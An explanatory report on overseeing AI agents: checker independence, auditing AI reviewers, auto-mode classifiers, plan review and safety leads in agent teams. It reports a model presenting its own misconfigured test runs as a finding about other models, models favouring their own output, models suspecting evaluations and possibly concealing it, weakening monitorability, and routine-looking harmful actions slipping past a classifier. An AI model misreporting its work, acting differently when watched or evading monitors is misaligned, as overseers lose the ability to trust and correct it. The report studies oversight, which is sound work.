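*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that a checker can share an agent's blind spots if it uses the same model, information or objective. Replacing the model may not be enough, because a different model can rely on the same incomplete record. A human reviewer has a similar problem if she sees only the agent's summary.

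In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks from their own work at the research group Epoch AI and graded the results by hand. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tested other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the other models' abilities. A checker that read only the write-up might well have accepted this conclusion, while one that inspected the settings could have found the mistake.

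Models can also be biased judges of quality. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round of Epoch AI's tests, models preferred their own output to better human work. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this kind of bias and could make it worse.

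This bias matters most when a model has to judge a report or choose between two designs, and probably less when it only has to recognise that a command will delete a database. Hiding the agent's explanations can also make a checker more independent. When Anthropic gave the auto-mode classifier the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions, it got worse at judging overreaching actions.

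A company can measure how much checkers' misses overlap by giving several checkers work with the same planted errors and counting how many errors all of them miss. It cannot calculate this from each checker's individual miss rate.

### Models that suspect a test

Planted errors are a good measure only if a model treats a test like ordinary work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has found that models often suspect they are being tested. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

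A model may suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently. But if its behaviour does change, it may be less reliable at work than its test results suggest, and people who use those results to decide how much to check will check too little. The same problem could affect AI reviewers. Anthropic's security team tests its own by trying to get malicious changes past them, and a reviewer that recognises the test may check more carefully than it normally would.

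Evaluators mainly detect these suspicions by reading the reasoning a model writes while it works. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, expects more capable models to conceal them better. Monitoring during ordinary use may also get harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

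Auto mode's classifier never receives the agent's written reasoning, so it can still block a dangerous-looking action when the agent hides a bad intention. A harmful action that looks routine would probably get through.

### Who checks the checker

At Anthropic, new AI reviewers begin on probation, when they can only post comments for a person to approve. Once a reviewer can approve changes itself, the company relies partly on people auditing a sample of its work. Because these audits examine ordinary work, they avoid the problem of tests that a reviewer can recognise.

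Audits need to be large or well targeted to find rare errors. Suppose AI reviewers approve 10,000 changes, of which 20 contain a serious error, and people audit 200. A random sample would contain 0.4 of these errors on average. If auditors noticed half of the errors they saw, they would find an average of one error in every five audits. Now suppose the company identifies 1,000 risky changes that contain 16 of the 20 errors, and takes all 200 from this group. The sample would contain about three errors, and auditors would find one or two of them. This improvement depends on the risk ratings. If a model assigns them, people won't audit the risky changes that it mistakenly rates as low risk.

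Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company does any of this. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers, and recorded which controls each one clearly described:

| | Documents that clearly described it |
|---|---|
| The tools an agent can use | 40 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 |
| A check placed before consequential actions | 6 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 |
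| A way to undo or repair harm | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

Under their strict standard, asking the same model again did not automatically count as an independent check, and retrying a failed task did not count as repair. More than half of the documents partly described an independent checker or a way to repair harm, but left out details such as what information the checker used or which effects were reversible.

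The counts cover only what the public can find out, so the systems may have these controls even where the documents don't mention them. Many of the papers were about other topics, and one person coded the documents. Shi and DiFranzo also chose documents with unusually detailed technical descriptions, so typical product pages may contain even less information.

They argue that detailed records can leave users to do the checking when it is too late to intervene. A complete log of a cancelled flight booking helps explain what went wrong, but it doesn't get the passenger a seat. Since every checker misses some errors, it matters how easily someone can repair the damage.

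### Whether easier checking leads to more delegation

If checking takes people less time, they may hand over more work, which could offset some of the safety gain. Anthropic reports that among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. This is consistent with a rebound but does not show that auto mode caused the difference. Auto mode was optional for these customers, so the people who adopted it may already have been the heaviest users of agents. They may also have split their work into smaller changes.

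Answering prompts probably takes too little time to explain a 25% increase. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day at 10 seconds each spends about 17 minutes on them, or 3.5% of an eight-hour day. If auto mode did cause the increase, most of it must have come from something else, such as agents no longer waiting for someone to answer. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode to run research agents overnight, and people review the results in the morning. Without auto mode, an agent that needed approval at midnight would do nothing until someone returned.

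The effect also depends on what people did before using auto mode. It makes delegation easier for someone who used to answer every prompt. But Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted it because tired engineers were bypassing the permission checks altogether. For those engineers, auto mode added a check without making delegation easier.

The change of default in August 2026 could provide better evidence. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps, but it gave no figures on how output had changed. A good comparison would include everyone who received the new default, even those who switched back to prompts. If Anthropic counted only the people who kept auto mode, it would again be comparing people who had chosen different ways of working.

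A 25% increase in pull requests, if real, would give whoever reviews the finished code more to do, but it would not mean that more work goes unchecked. A team that spends 40 hours a week on review would need 50 to review the additional changes as thoroughly. Auto mode removes prompts during the work but does not provide the extra 10 hours for review.

Growth in output can also outweigh a fall in the incident rate. At Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, pull requests had grown to about 2.5 times their earlier level by the first quarter of 2026, and incidents had risen from about 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 32. Incidents per pull request had therefore fallen by about 30%, while total incidents had risen by more than 70%. Honeycomb says its safeguards, including code review and limited access, made outages less severe, so total harm may have grown less than the number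 of incidents.

### Directing human attention

Companies can also ask people to check fewer things more carefully, for example by having them review the agent's plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that they take plans more seriously. A plan describes the whole job in ordinary language, and the user sees it before the agent has done much work. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% does not measure how many errors they catch. Researchers could test whether users catch more errors in plans by inserting the same dangerous step into a plan for some users and a permission prompt for others.

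Reviewing a plan can't catch an agent that departs from it, so people may also need to approve irreversible actions as they come up. In Anthropic's February study, 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible. At that rate, a person overseeing 1,000 actions would need to review about eight. Spending two minutes on each of those would take 16 minutes, while spending 10 seconds on every action would take almost three hours.

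Shi and DiFranzo argue that such a gate should come immediately before the consequential step and show exactly what will change. For a flight booking, it would show the itinerary, the final price and the travellers affected. A prompt such as "Shall I proceed?" is too vague to help. However, someone has to identify the irreversible actions correctly, and people may still approve by habit if nearly all requests are harmless.

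Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents should recognise when an instruction is permissible but ambiguous enough to need a person's confirmation. An agent with this ability might have asked which branches to delete before it cleaned up Anthropic's shared server. They did not test whether their framework reduces errors.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos ran an experiment with 199 people to test three ways of forcing people to reflect before they accept an AI's answer. Some participants had to make their own decision before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Participants followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were simply shown the suggestion and an explanation. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others, and participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that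 helped most.

In later studies, the results depended on the exercise. In the experiment on AI-written plans, examining assumptions worked better than considering "what if" questions. Microsoft's display listed the agent's assumptions but did not reduce the number of wrong answers people accepted. Showing people the assumptions may help less than having them think the assumptions through.

The poor ratings are also a practical problem, because a forced pause slows delegation and people can switch to a product without one. A 30-second pause before each of 100 actions would add 50 minutes, but pausing only before three irreversible ones would add 90 seconds. Companies that use forced reflection will probably have to reserve it for a few important decisions.

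### A safety lead for teams of agents

When several agents work together, each may check its own part while none checks the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the job among eight programmers. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

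The researchers set two conflicting goals for the software: catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. With 28 sepsis cases among 100 test patients, catching 95% means treating at least 27 people. At $4,000 for each person treated and $500 for everyone else, the average cost is at least $1,445, so the agents had to either miss too many cases or overspend.

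Teams usually missed more cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, but only about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows how much various changes improved on the ordinary team across all five models:

| | Increase in share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24 points |
| Group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) |
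| Written safety specification | 15 points |
| Named safety lead | 26 points |
| Specification and safety lead | 32 points |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the safety of the finished system and allowed to change any file. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Only combining a safety lead with a specification reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent.

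Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the assembled software and, in the most capable model's teams, less likely to fix harm they found. Differences in testing, finding harm and trying to fix it accounted for 76% of the improvement from a safety lead, but only 6% of that from a specification. The specification seems to have made agents more cautious without making them check more.

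The improved software caught more cases by treating more patients, which also raised costs. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation, the combination of lead and specification again worked best, but for one model it closed only part of the gap. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap there. All the agents were Claude models, and another Claude model judged from their transcripts whether they had tested or fixed anything.

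The experiments included no human supervisors, so they can't show whether a safety lead makes oversight easier for people. It plausibly could, because a person responsible for nine agents could start with the lead's tests of the finished system instead of reading nine logs. But the lead runs on the same model as the other agents and may overlook the same problems, so the person would still need to run some of their own tests.
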